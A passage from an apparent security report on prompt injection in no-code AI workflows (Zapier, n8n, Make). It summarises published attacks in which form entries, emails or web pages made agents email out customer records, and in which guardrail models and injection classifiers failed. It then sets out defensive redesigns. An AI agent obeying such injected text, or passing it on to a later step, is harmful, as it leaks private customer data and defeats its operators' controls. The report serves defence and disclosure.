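In example B, by contrast, an injected instruction can reach no customer records, because no customer data goes into the prompt. The only private material is the prompt itself and perhaps the list of 50 companies, from which a competitor might learn something about the company's plans. The flow writes to a shared sheet and a chat channel read by staff. Apart from the link previews, images and formulas described above, an attacker has no obvious way to get anything back.

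Altered output is the more realistic harm. The flow writes 50 summaries every morning. An attacker who controls one page can falsify one of them if each page has its own prompt, and in principle all 50 if the pages share a prompt.

A competitor can get a false claim into the flow's summary without injection, by announcing a fake price cut on its own page. With injection, it can also change what the flow reports about other companies, if their pages are in the same prompt, or put a message in the chat channel that seems to come from the flow owner's own automation. A link to a fake login page would be more convincing there than in a stranger's email.

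The harm a false summary does depends on how people use the sheet. If a salesperson reads the summaries and checks anything surprising, a false one wastes some time. If another flow uses the figures to adjust the company's own prices, nobody may check them. The Friday briefing flow also reads the sheet, which adds a further risk. If someone later gives its agent access to the customer database, that flow will meet all three conditions for a leak. The text that triggers the leak would come through example B, which looked harmless when a reviewer examined it separately.

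### Platform flaws and malicious add-ons

Everything so far assumes that the platform enforces its own settings and only the model goes wrong. A flaw in the platform can break that assumption without any injected instruction. MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection* (2025) describes CVE-2025-68613, a flaw that let a logged-in user run code on the server with n8n's own privileges. In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Unauthenticated File Access via Improper Webhook Request Handling* (2026) describes CVE-2026-21858, which let an outsider read files on the server without logging in, through certain workflows that use a form. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) warned that by January 2026 somebody had published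 code that combined the two flaws to let someone without an account run commands. Version 1.121.1 fixes both flaws but is long out of date, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *n8n security advisory (AV26-880)* (2026) covers new flaws in releases as recent as September. Companies that host n8n themselves have to install these updates, and many are late. Hinton's *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (2026) reports that the scanning company Censys found 113,926 n8n servers reachable from the internet. Of those whose version it could read, 76% ran a release with at least one critical flaw, although some of the flaws need particular settings to work.

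Add-ons can do similar damage. n8n lets users install community nodes, which are steps published by outside developers, and these run with the same access as n8n itself. Raj and Plate (2026), in *n8mare on auth street*, describe a January campaign that included a node posing as a Google Ads integration. The node asked for the user's credentials in what looked like a normal n8n form, and n8n encrypted and stored them properly. But n8n decrypts a credential for the node that uses it, so when the workflow ran, the node could send the credentials to the attacker. In June, OSV's *Malicious code in n8n-nodes-security-test-poc (npm)* (2026) recorded another supposed community node, built to look for cloud credentials on the server. No tool setting or approval step in example A would stop such a node, so a reviewer should list every community node on the server along with the flow's own steps.

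## What tested attacks on such flows achieved

The worst cases above assume that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Security researchers have tested that assumption on working agents, usually by building a flow themselves and attacking it from outside. Most of them work for companies that sell protection for AI agents, so they have more reason to publish successful attacks than failed ones. Their tests are good evidence of what can happen, but they don't reliably show how often it would.

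### A sales form that led to leaked customer records

The test closest to a Zapier flow is described in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP*. PromptArmor built a sales flow from three agent steps in Agent Builder, OpenAI's tool for assembling AI workflows with little or no code. The flow ran at OpenAI, but it reached all its tools (Google, Gmail and the customer database Salesforce) through Zapier's Model Context Protocol (MCP) service.

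```
public Google Form → AGENT STEP 1: read the form responses
                   → AGENT STEP 2: fetch the past week's new Salesforce records
                   → AGENT STEP 3: write to prospects
                                   (tools: send Gmail, create Salesforce contact)
```

PromptArmor then submitted the form, as any stranger could, with a prompt injection in the response. Step 1 copied the response into its output. Step 2 added the Salesforce records and passed both on. Step 3 followed the injected instruction and emailed the records to the attacker.

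Someone checking these steps one at a time might have approved the first two, since step 1 read strangers' text but had no customer data, and step 2 had customer data but no email tool. Dividing the work didn't help because each step passed everything to the next, so the last one met all three conditions for a leak.

In its displayed reasoning in step 1, the model recognised the injected instruction and decided not to follow it. It also concluded that it could keep processing the text as usual as long as it didn't carry out the request itself, so it passed the instruction on word for word to a later step, which obeyed it. A test of step 1 alone would have suggested that the attack had failed.

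PromptArmor left human approval switched off, arguing that companies it had observed run such flows without approval and that people build them to take themselves out of the loop. In a second version, it placed Agent Builder's guardrail step, with default settings, just before step 3. The guardrail used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to look for attempts to manipulate the flow, and would have ended the run if the model was at least 70% confident that it had found one. The guardrail returned "passed" and let the injected text through to step 3.

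According to PromptArmor, OpenAI already acknowledges that injected text can manipulate flows built with Agent Builder even when builders use the protections provided. OpenAI advises builders to keep a person in the loop, use fixed output formats and recent models, keep outside text out of developer messages, and switch on the guardrail. PromptArmor objects that this leaves the defence to the product's intended users, who may not understand the threat. Both positions are reasonable. The test is known to have used only one of the five measures, and not the one most likely to have stopped the email, so it is better evidence about flows that busy salespeople build than about flows that follow OpenAI's advice.

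### An inbox agent that emailed out a customer file

Sharbat's attack on a copied customer-service agent, mentioned earlier, closely resembles Example A. The consulting firm McKinsey built the original agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool for building agents, and Microsoft showcased it. The agent monitored an inbox, looked up customer details and forwarded each request to the right employee. Researchers at the security company Zenity made a simplified replica and connected it to Salesforce. Any incoming email could trigger it, as in the original, and no step required a person's approval.

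Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how researchers first got the agent to email them the names of its knowledge files and a list of its tools. Using those names, they sent an email that made the agent return the entire contents of a file recording which employee looked after which customer. Another email made it query Salesforce and send back several dozen records, as many as would fit in one message. Nobody at the receiving end had to click on anything. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* notes that the replica used a Salesforce sandbox, a separate environment for testing, so the attack exposed no real customers.

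An outsider can't open an agent's settings, but in this test the agent revealed the relevant ones when the attacker asked by email. Builders shouldn't assume that attackers don't know which tools an agent has.

The leaked file had only about 10 rows, but Zenity estimates that the agent could leak about 100 at a time. That is a fifth of the upper limit of 500 records per email calculated for example A. At 100 records per email, copying all 12,000 would take 120 emails, still less than a third of the inbox's daily traffic.

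Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March, issued a fix on April 24, rated it critical and paid a bounty of $8,000. Zenity's original emails then stopped working. From its tests, Zenity thinks the fix was mainly a classifier that recognises injected text, and it warns that differently worded attacks can still succeed. Such a classifier makes attacks harder, but if one gets through, the agent can still reach the same records and write to the same people.

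Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) comments on a report by security researchers. Its author is instinctively suspicious of such reports because so many are overhyped, but found this one sobering for anyone planning to introduce Copilot agents.

### Tests on forms, records and email in 2026

Researchers found the same pattern in several products in 2026. In April, the start-up Capsule Security published two attacks, ShareLeak on Copilot Studio and PipeLeak on Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce (CSO Online, *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks*, 2026). In September, Zenity published SalesBleed, another attack on Agentforce (Infosecurity Magazine, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). The latest is ReLeak, an attack on the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, which Cato AI Labs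 published on December 3 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026).

| Test | How the text got in | How the data got out | Safeguards | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareLeak | A comments field in a SharePoint form | Email to the attacker | Microsoft's checks flagged the behaviour, but the data still left | Microsoft patched it |
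| PipeLeak | A public sales-enquiry form, which an employee later asked the agent to review | Email to the attacker | Human approval was available but optional | Salesforce called the leak "configuration-specific" |
| SalesBleed | A public sales-enquiry form, saved as a customer record | Links or images in the agent's output | A filter on outgoing links, which the attack got around | Salesforce fixed the filter on August 18 |
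| ReLeak | An email to an employee | Image addresses, links in generated files, and code that the assistant ran | Microsoft's protections against injected text, which failed | Microsoft patched all three routes between September and November |

In ShareLeak, Microsoft's safety system flagged a problem but the email still went out, so anyone relying on a check needs to know whether it stops the run or only records a concern. Claw Times (2026) dates Capsule's report to November 24, 2025 and the patch to January 15, 2026, and describes the leak as a failure of that patch. However, CSO Online says Microsoft patched the problem after Capsule disclosed it, and mentions no leak since.

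Salesforce and Capsule disagreed about who should have prevented PipeLeak. Salesforce pointed out that customers could have turned on human approval. Capsule replied that requiring manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and blamed insecure defaults. Claw Times, citing the technology news site VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce then fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions.

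SalesBleed didn't need an email tool. The form entry stayed in the customer database until an agent processed it during normal work. The agent then put company names and deal sizes where a web lookup would send them out. The test showed that outside text can still be dangerous after it is stored in a record, and that output can leak data when a program displays it. Zenity argues that the risk isn't specific to Agentforce.

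ReLeak concerns an assistant that employees talk to, not an automated flow, but it is the best indication of the current situation. The employee only had to make an ordinary request that led Copilot to process the attacker's email. Cato's researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious messages, which makes it easier to find one that works. Microsoft can afford far more protection than a small business can build into a Zap, and its defences still failed against a determined team. Cato knew of no customers attacked this way.

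Most of these tests aimed to steal data, but attacks on an agent that can change records can also cause financial losses. In a test by the security company Tenable, an agent built in Copilot Studio leaked credit card data and booked a trip for $0 (*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, 2025).

### How JAW tested public templates

Each test so far involves one flow that researchers chose. JAW, the tool by Fendley and colleagues, gives a broader picture because it examines workflows that other people published. The researchers collected all 9,154 templates in n8n's public gallery and 112,568 GitHub workflows from repositories active in the year to March 2026.

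JAW first spends an average of 52 seconds reading each workflow's configuration to see whether an outsider's text can reach an agent. If it can, JAW runs the workflow in an isolated test environment with fake credentials. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then writes an attack, checks how far it got and tries again. For 90% of the workflows that reached this stage, JAW finished within an hour.

JAW counts a credential theft as successful only if the planted credential turns up somewhere an outsider could read it. For other goals, it requires a concrete effect, such as an altered database or the output of a command. A model may help decode the evidence, but it never decides whether the attack worked. Each workflow on the list has therefore been hijacked in a test, from the outsider's message through to the harm.

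JAW hijacked 4,174 of the GitHub workflows, or 3.7%, and eight of the n8n templates, or 0.09%. Fendley and colleagues name two of those eight:

- "Chat-with-DB" lets people question a Postgres database by chat. Messages from an outsider led to SQL injection, meaning that the attacker's own database commands ran.
- "Cybersecurity-Bot" answers messages on Telegram, a messaging service, and has a tool that runs commands on the server. An outsider's message made it run the attacker's commands.

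Both templates gave the agent a generic tool with no useful limit of its own, and neither template had any defence in its prompt or code. The researchers reported both templates but list no acknowledgement or fix for either. Their GitHub reports, however, led to fixes and bounties from companies including Google and Anthropic.

Neither of the two named cases involved an email or a web page. JAW treats an email's subject, body, headers and attachments as text an attacker can write, so the study included email-triggered templates, but these two cases don't establish that JAW hijacked one.

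### What the two percentages mean

The 0.09% rate depends heavily on which templates are counted, so it doesn't show that n8n flows are about 40 times safer than GitHub workflows. The 9,154 templates include every template in the gallery, and many contain no model, so they can't be hijacked this way. Eight hijacked templates would be 0.13% of the 6,003 templates with a language model that Tang and colleagues collected separately, and 0.8% of the 999 whose main job was planning or carrying out multi-step work. These figures are rough, since the two collections differ and the eight may not all fall in the narrower group.

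A likely explanation for the low number is that many templates send the model's answer to a destination the builder set in advance, which leaves an attacker little to hijack. Human approval can't explain it, because Tang and colleagues found an approval step between the model and an outside action in only 167 of their templates, or 2.8%. In 1,592 templates, or 27%, the model's output went straight to an outside action with no check in between.

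Those templates may still be harmful, because JAW's tests don't cover false output. For example, an attacker could get example B to post a wrong price in the chat channel.

JAW may also miss workflows that a person could hijack. It marks a path as unknown when it can't analyse the code along it, and a template tested with a stand-in for a real customer database may behave differently in use. The count of eight is best read as a minimum for the templates as published.

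Applying results from templates to live flows adds more uncertainty, and the risk could be higher or lower. A template may have thousands of copies in use or none. Someone who copies one may switch to a better model and remove a dangerous tool, or may add a mailbox and the company's customer records. Copying a template also gives attackers information, because its prompt and list of tools are public. Fendley and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps an attack, using nine combinations of workflow and model across three GitHub workflows. JAW succeeded on all nine, in between two and six attempts on average. Without its profile of the agent's tools, it failed on four.

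The 4,174 GitHub workflows share 15 widely used components, so one flaw in a component can put hundreds of workflows on the list. Most of the GitHub examples the researchers list ended in a leaked credential, whereas n8n doesn't normally place credentials where the agent can read them. This probably accounts for part of the gap, and it means attackers of n8n flows have to work through the attached tools.

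Wang and colleagues' GitHub results also work out to 3.7%, but the match with JAW's figure is a coincidence. They counted vulnerable paths in workflows with AI steps, while JAW's figure is based on workflows, and its total includes those without AI steps.

The models in the study are also older than those a builder can choose in December 2026, so it is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a new flow on a current model. It is better evidence of what the tools allow once a model has been hijacked. Both named n8n templates used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, and many newer models resist injection better. Some of the GitHub workflows used later models, and JAW also hijacked one that ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had defences in both its prompt and its code.

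### Attacks on live flows

There appears to be no confirmed public case from 2025 or 2026 in which outside text hijacked a company's live flow on Zapier, n8n or Make. Security reports about the three platforms describe other things:

- **Zapier.** Adversa AI's *Zapier Agent Security Risks* records that attackers tampered with a software package that Zapier publishes for developers, in a way that could steal credentials, and that Zapier confirmed the unauthorised changes. The attack went through the software supply chain and needed no injected instruction.
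- **Make.** Adversa AI's *Make Agent Security Risks* argues that Make's default settings meet all three conditions for a leak, because its webhooks (web addresses that start a scenario) accept data from anyone, its scenarios hold access to customer records, and they can send requests anywhere. That is an assessment of the platform, and a particular scenario may meet fewer of the conditions.
- **n8n.** Attackers have exploited the server flaws and published the malicious community nodes described earlier. Criminals have also used n8n to host phishing pages. In that case the criminal is the one running the workflow, much as they might rent any web server, and nobody else's flow is hijacked.

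Incident databases can record researchers' tests as real attacks, so counting their entries can overstate the number of attacks. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers Capsule's findings on Copilot Studio and Agentforce. Its AI-generated explanation classes them as an incident with realised harm, on the grounds that attackers exploited the flaws in practice. But CSO Online describes demonstrations by researchers, and STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) lists Microsoft's status for the ShareLeak flaw as "Not Exploited". Commercial interest can add to the confusion. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) shows that Capsule published the two attacks as it launched its product, under the heading "real-world disclosures".

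The closest example to a real attack comes from software development. Wang and colleagues cite the Clinejection case, in which an instruction injected into a public bug report, along with tampered files that GitHub stores between runs, compromised a release workflow. This opened the way to publishing an unauthorised software package. As with a support inbox, anyone could submit text that an agent would read.

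The absence of known cases on the three platforms is only modest reassurance. In example A, a successful attack would appear in the run history as a normal run in which an email arrived and the agent looked up some records and sent a reply. No step would fail and no alert would go off. A small company might never notice the attack, and if it did, it would have little reason to publish the details. Attackers may also still find ordinary phishing easier.

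## Redesigning the flow so that outside text cannot cause a leak

The worst case for example A assumes that the model obeys every instruction in a stranger's email. A builder can't rule that out, but can limit what the stranger would gain. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard, so they recommend agents that do one job within deliberate limits. Most flows on Zapier, n8n and Make already do only one job, so the advice is easier to follow there.

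The changes below run roughly from strongest to weakest, judged by what an attacker could still get from a fully obedient model.

### Removing one of the three conditions

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of these things: read untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision. The options Meta works through for an email assistant also apply to example A.

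| Property removed | How | Cost in example A | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Only trusted senders can start the flow | It stops being a public support inbox | Attacks from a trusted sender's stolen mailbox, or through text stored in records |
| Private data and sensitive systems | The agent has no customer database | Replies can't mention the customer's order | Wrong or abusive messages from the company's address |
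| Changing things or communicating | The agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each message | Staff time and slower replies | A false or leaky message that the person misses |

Meta's last property is broader than Willison's, so a flow that reads strangers' emails, looks up customers and edits their records breaks Meta's rule even if it never sends a message. That seems right, since an attacker could still corrupt the records.

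Evoke Security (2025) objects that asking a person to check messages shifts the burden to users, which it considers a known failure. Meta concedes that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Meta also says the rule doesn't protect against misinformation in the agent's answer.

Taking a tool away from an agent helps only if it happens early enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof about agents that follow a plan fixed before they read anything untrusted. In the proof, a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. An attacker who sees the agent's messages, but not their timing, then learns nothing through injection that the plan itself would not have disclosed. The proof assumes that each injected instruction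 triggers a single call.

Removing the agent's email-sending tool after it has read outside text can be too late. If the agent reads an email and then a private record before it loses the tool, an instruction injected through the email can make it send the record. Removing the tool after the email but before the record is still too late if the agent already held something private, such as data from an earlier session.

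Dongol excludes agents in which the model chooses every call, so the proof doesn't cover an ordinary agent step, but its lesson about order still applies. In example A, an agent whose email tool is withdrawn when it reads an email can't answer that email, so the reply has to come from a later step that the builder controls.

### Replacing an agent step with a model step

When a job always takes the same steps, the builder can put them on the canvas and use the model only for the part that needs language. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the general pattern plan-then-execute. The system fixes its list of actions before any untrusted text arrives, so the text can't add to the list. A general assistant needs a model to write a new plan for every request, whereas the builder of a flow writes the plan once and a colleague can review it.

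In example A, this change would stop the model from repeating lookups and choosing its own tools. The flow would look up one customer, call the model once and send at most one reply. It could no longer check a second order or search old correspondence unless the builder added a step for that. An agent step is worth considering where the necessary steps differ from case to case, but many support inboxes have few such cases.

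An attacker can still influence the values that pass through a fixed plan. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant reads today's calendar and emails it to the user's boss. Text in a calendar entry can't make the assistant write to anyone else, but it can change the body of the email to anything. An attacker may also be able to steer the flow into one of its existing branches, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering.

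### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Researchers have tried to keep the benefits of a fixed plan for tasks whose steps aren't set in advance. In 2023 Willison proposed using two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes along the quarantined model's answers, which the privileged model can use without reading.

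CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs something from an email or a web page, the interpreter asks the quarantined model to extract it.
3. The interpreter tags each value with information about where it came from.
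4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against policies, such as a rule about who may receive private data.

An injected instruction can therefore alter a value, but it can't add a tool call, and a policy can stop the altered value from being used.

In later tests, CaMeL greatly improved security but lowered task performance by very different amounts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as teams of cooperating agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL cut the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against those two models only 1.5% and 0% of the time, so they had little to gain from it in these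 tests. The researchers warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might succeed more often.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested subtler attacks that leave the task alone but corrupt one of its details. In one case, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. Such attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 1.3% with CaMeL. However, when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 13.3% of the tasks, compared with 95.3% without the defence. Part of its security probably comes from completing so few tasks, since it avoids wrong refunds whenever it issues none. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with attack success falling from 17.5% to 2.5% and a usefulness score of 27.5%.

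Policies probably explain much of the difference in cost. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules that required important values, such as a recipient or an amount, to come from trusted fields. Peters-Gill and colleagues relied on the fixed plan alone. *MetaPI* (2026) points out that CaMeL's default policy allows every tool call, so an unconfigured CaMeL system protects the sequence of actions but not the values in them.

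*ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than lightweight defences because it writes long programs. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach to agents that run shell commands and found no clear security gain, though it limits that conclusion to its own adaptation.

CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. All three ran CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary on Slack, but an instruction hidden in the database made it also email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinating agent had put the summary into the instructions for the third agent, which treated it as its user's request. The sales flow that PromptArmor attacked had a similar weakness. To fix this, the researchers pass instructions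 and data between agents in separate channels, and an interpreter blocks tool results from entering the instructions. In their tests, this stopped the remaining attacks.

For a repetitive job, a flow's builder can get most of this separation without a planning model, because the canvas already holds the plan and a model step with no tools can do the reading. The builder still has to control the values that step outputs, and most of the changes below are meant to do that.

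### Accepting only a fixed set of answers

An attacker can do very little with a model step that can return only one of a few prepared answers. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let a quarantined model pass only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list to the model that takes actions. They compared ordinary agents with restricted ones on three tasks.

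| Job | Attack success, ordinary → restricted | Tasks completed, ordinary → restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging meetings by email | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Shopping on a site with customer reviews | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The meeting scheduler worked just as well because it needed only a list of time slots from each email. Bug fixing worked less well because it depends on the details in a written bug report. For any flow, a builder can ask how much of the stranger's wording the next step needs.

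The builder has the model step choose one of, say, five categories and puts an ordinary filter after it. The filter should require an exact match, because one that only checks whether the answer contains a word would let extra text through. Answers that don't match go to a colleague. Each branch after the filter should use text the builder typed, not the model's output. If the model returns a number, the filter should also limit its range, because a very long number can carry data.

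Jacob and colleagues note that an attacker can still deceive the quarantined model into returning misleading values, which can send a flow down the wrong branch. The builder also has to think of the categories in advance, and someone has to handle manually whatever doesn't fit.

### Keeping private data away from the model that reads the email

A stranger's text can influence only the model step, and the model can't reveal private data that the flow fetches after that step. In a support flow, for example, the model would choose the category "order status", and then an ordinary step would look up the order and insert its status into a prepared reply.

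Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a related pattern, context minimisation, for a chatbot that answers in natural language. One call turns the customer's message into a database query. The system then drops the message, and the model writes the answer from the query and its results alone. The answer reads better than a template but can't respond to anything the query left out. The builder should pass the model only fields that staff control.

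When a reply depends on both the email and the customer's data, the flow can look up the sender's own record before the model step and give the model only that record along with the email. Dongol suggests judging such a design by comparing it with the same flow running a model that ignores all injected instructions. If the sender could have got the same information from that model just by asking, they have gained nothing from the injection. By that standard, telling customers about their own orders is not a leak, but including an internal credit rating would be.

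The lookup should use the email address from the trigger, without the display name, and require an exact match on the whole address. If it finds no customer, or more than one, the flow should pass the email to a colleague.

### Taking the recipient from the flow's own data

The model should never supply the address to which a flow sends private data. An attacker may be able to exploit a model-supplied address without injecting any instructions. *SPA* (2026) explains that an agent can follow exactly the sequence of actions its user wanted and still use an attacker's bank account as the destination, because it took the account number from untrusted text. Having a separate model without tools extract the address doesn't make it safe either. In an example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a recipient address that such a model extracts from an email keeps its "untrusted" label, so a policy can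 check for that label before anything is sent.

Limiting an agent to the right tools doesn't prevent these leaks. Zhang and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a policy that a model writes for the task. Attacks still succeeded 15.4% of the time, compared with 17.0% without it, because they used tools the task needed and changed only the values passed to them. The researchers suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it.

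A builder can map the recipient from a trusted source. For internal messages, this is an address typed into the step, and for customers, it is the address in the company's own record. Where the recipient has to vary, an ordinary filter can compare it with an allowlist just before the send step, a check that the email service Nylas also recommends for agents that send email. Messages to new recipients will fail until somebody adds them to the allowlist. The filter also doesn't check the message itself, so a permitted recipient can still receive false or private text.

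### Saving a draft

A flow can save a reply as a draft in the mailbox for a colleague to send. In n8n's Gmail step, the builder does this with the "Draft" resource and the "Create" operation. n8n's *Draft Operations* lists options for the recipients, CC, BCC and "Send Replies To", and the model should control none of them. "Send Replies To" is easy to miss, but if an attacker sets it, the customer's answer to an apparently normal message goes to the attacker. The builder should also choose plain text as the email type, for the reasons given earlier.

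If a colleague spends a minute checking each of the 80 daily replies in example A, reviewing drafts takes 80 minutes a day. Even a careful reader may miss a leak, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injected instruction can hide private data in a reply using characters that don't display. An ordinary step can strip such characters before the flow saves the draft. Giving the model only the sender's own record is better protection, since the model then has little private data to leak.

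### Narrower connections and named domains

These measures matter most when a colleague later edits the flow, or when one of the stronger controls fails. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is authorized to do there.

Each flow should therefore have its own connection with as few permissions as the job allows. In example A, that could be a read-only database account limited to the columns that replies use. If something goes wrong, the company can revoke that connection without stopping its other flows. However, separate connections mean more accounts to create and renew, and some services don't divide their permissions finely enough. Gmail's permission for creating drafts also allows sending, so only the choice of operation prevents a drafts-only flow from sending email.

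Web requests should be limited to a list of named domains. It is safest if the builder types the full address and the model supplies at most a short value from a fixed list. If an agent has to follow links, Meta suggests letting it open only addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones it put together itself. Redirects should be off, because a permitted address could otherwise lead to a different site.

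n8n has a domain setting, but its purpose is narrower than its name suggests. The builder opens a credential and chooses "Specific Domains" under "Allowed HTTP Request Domains", as Guideflow's *How to restrict HTTP request domains to specific domains in n8n* shows. Corgea's *n8n*, a copy of a security advisory, explains that this list controls which servers may receive the credential's secret. A web request with no credential attached is therefore outside its protection, and its address can still carry data.

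n8n has also had trouble enforcing the list:

- Wildcard entries let requests reach unintended domains until version 1.121.0. GCVE's *n8n's domain allowlist bypass enables credential exfiltration* advised users who couldn't update to name each domain explicitly.
- The AI Agents feature ignored the list for tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol. MITRE (2026) records fixes in versions 2.27.4 and 2.28.1.
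- The GraphQL node, which queries web services, ignored it too, according to Rapid7. The fixes are in versions 1.123.64, 2.29.8 and 2.30.1.
- Several other AI nodes did the same before version 2.32.1, as Rapid7 also reports.

Exploiting any of the four flaws required an account on the n8n server, so a stranger with only an email address couldn't use them directly. They matter most where many staff share credentials.

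### Example A rebuilt

The order in which the builder makes these changes shows which ones reduce the leak.

| State of the flow | Records one email could expose |
|---|---|
| Original agent step | 500 |
| Replies can go only to the sender | 500 |
| Each lookup returns one record | 10 |
| The lookup always uses the sender's address | 1, the sender's own |
| A model step replaces the agent step | 1, the sender's own |
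| The model only picks a category, and templates supply the text | The few fields in the template, from the sender's own record |

Locking the recipient to the sender's address changes nothing in this table because the attacker is the sender. Preventing the model from choosing the search term helps most and takes a builder about a minute. Repeated attacks then return the same record each time.

The full redesign looks like this:

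```
new email → FILTER: did the sender's domain pass DMARC?        no → colleague
          → MODEL STEP: pick one of five categories
          → FILTER: exact match with the list?                 no → colleague
          → look up the record with exactly the sender's address
             "order status", "invoice copy", "returns policy"
                  → fill in template → send to the address in the record
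             "other"
                  → MODEL STEP: write reply from the email and that record
                  → save as draft to the address in the record
             "no reply needed" → stop
```

If templates can answer 50 of the 80 daily emails that need a reply, the other 30 become drafts, which at two minutes each take someone an hour a day. The DMARC filter will also send some genuine customers' emails to a colleague, because their domains don't support the check.

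The flow needs that filter because it relies on the sender's address to select the record. An email can also name a separate reply-to address, and mail programs normally send replies there. If the flow found the record through the From line but answered the reply-to address, someone could forge a customer's address in the From line, put their own in the reply-to field, and receive that customer's data. Sending to the address in the record prevents this, as long as no step in the flow lets a stranger change that address. The remaining risk is that an attacker controls the customer's real mailbox.

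A builder who can't spare the hour might let the model's free-text replies go out automatically. The exposure is still one record, but the text may be wrong or abusive. A stranger could get the model to promise a refund or insult a competitor, then publish a screenshot, a risk that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe for customer-service chatbots. Forged addresses also become more dangerous, because a stranger who writes in a customer's name could make the company's real support address send that customer a link to a fake login page. Templates prevent this, and removing links from free-text replies makes it harder.

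### Example B rebuilt

Example B has no customer records to protect, so its redesign mainly aims to limit false output. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a map-reduce pattern for this kind of work, in which a separate model call handles each document and a later step combines the results. With 50 pages, the flow makes 50 model calls each morning, and a malicious page can falsify only its own summary.

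```
every morning → for each of the 50 addresses:
                fetch page → MODEL STEP: price change (up / down / none),

new price (number), short summary
                           → FILTER: valid choice, price within range?   no → colleague
                           → write to sheet as plain text
              → post to chat: companies with a price change, with links
                              from the flow's own list
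```

The company's name and the link come from the staff's list, so text on one page can't appear as news about another company or put a link in the chat channel. The written summary goes into its own column, marked as unverified. Storing it as plain text keeps the spreadsheet from treating it as a formula.

The separate calls can't compare companies, so the flow has to do that with ordinary arithmetic. A median is a good choice because one false price barely moves it. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent used medians for the same purpose when combining scores from customer reviews.

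The colleague's Friday briefing should likewise read the price columns but not the summaries, use a model step, and send the result to a fixed list of sales staff. If someone later adds customer data to the prompt, the summaries must still stay out of it.

No redesign of the flow will detect a false price that another company publishes on its own page. If a business uses the scraped figures to set its own prices, an ordinary filter can limit the damage, for instance by sending any change of more than 5% to a colleague to check.

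## Deciding where a human approval step must sit

A builder can't always redesign a flow this far. A support agent may have to search old correspondence before it answers, or write to someone whose address isn't on record. The usual fallback is an approval step, which pauses the flow until a person accepts or declines the next action. Where the builder puts the pause determines which leaks it can stop.

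Approval steps prevent leaks only if every route from private data to a place an attacker can read passes through at least one of them. A reviewer can check this on a diagram of the flow by crossing out the approval steps and every line that runs through them. If a path still connects the private data to somewhere an outsider can read, data can leave without approval. If the harm would be a deleted record or an undeserved refund, the approval step has to come before that action, even if no outsider can read the result.

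### The routes out of example A

Flows tend to gain tools over time. Suppose a colleague has added two to the original agent in example A. One fetches web pages, so that the agent can look up a parcel on a courier's site. The other adds notes to customer records, and customers can read these notes when they log in to their accounts. The customer database can now leak in three ways:

```
customer database → agent → email       → anyone whose address the model enters
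customer database → agent → web request → whoever runs the website
customer database → agent → record note → the customer who logs in to that account
```

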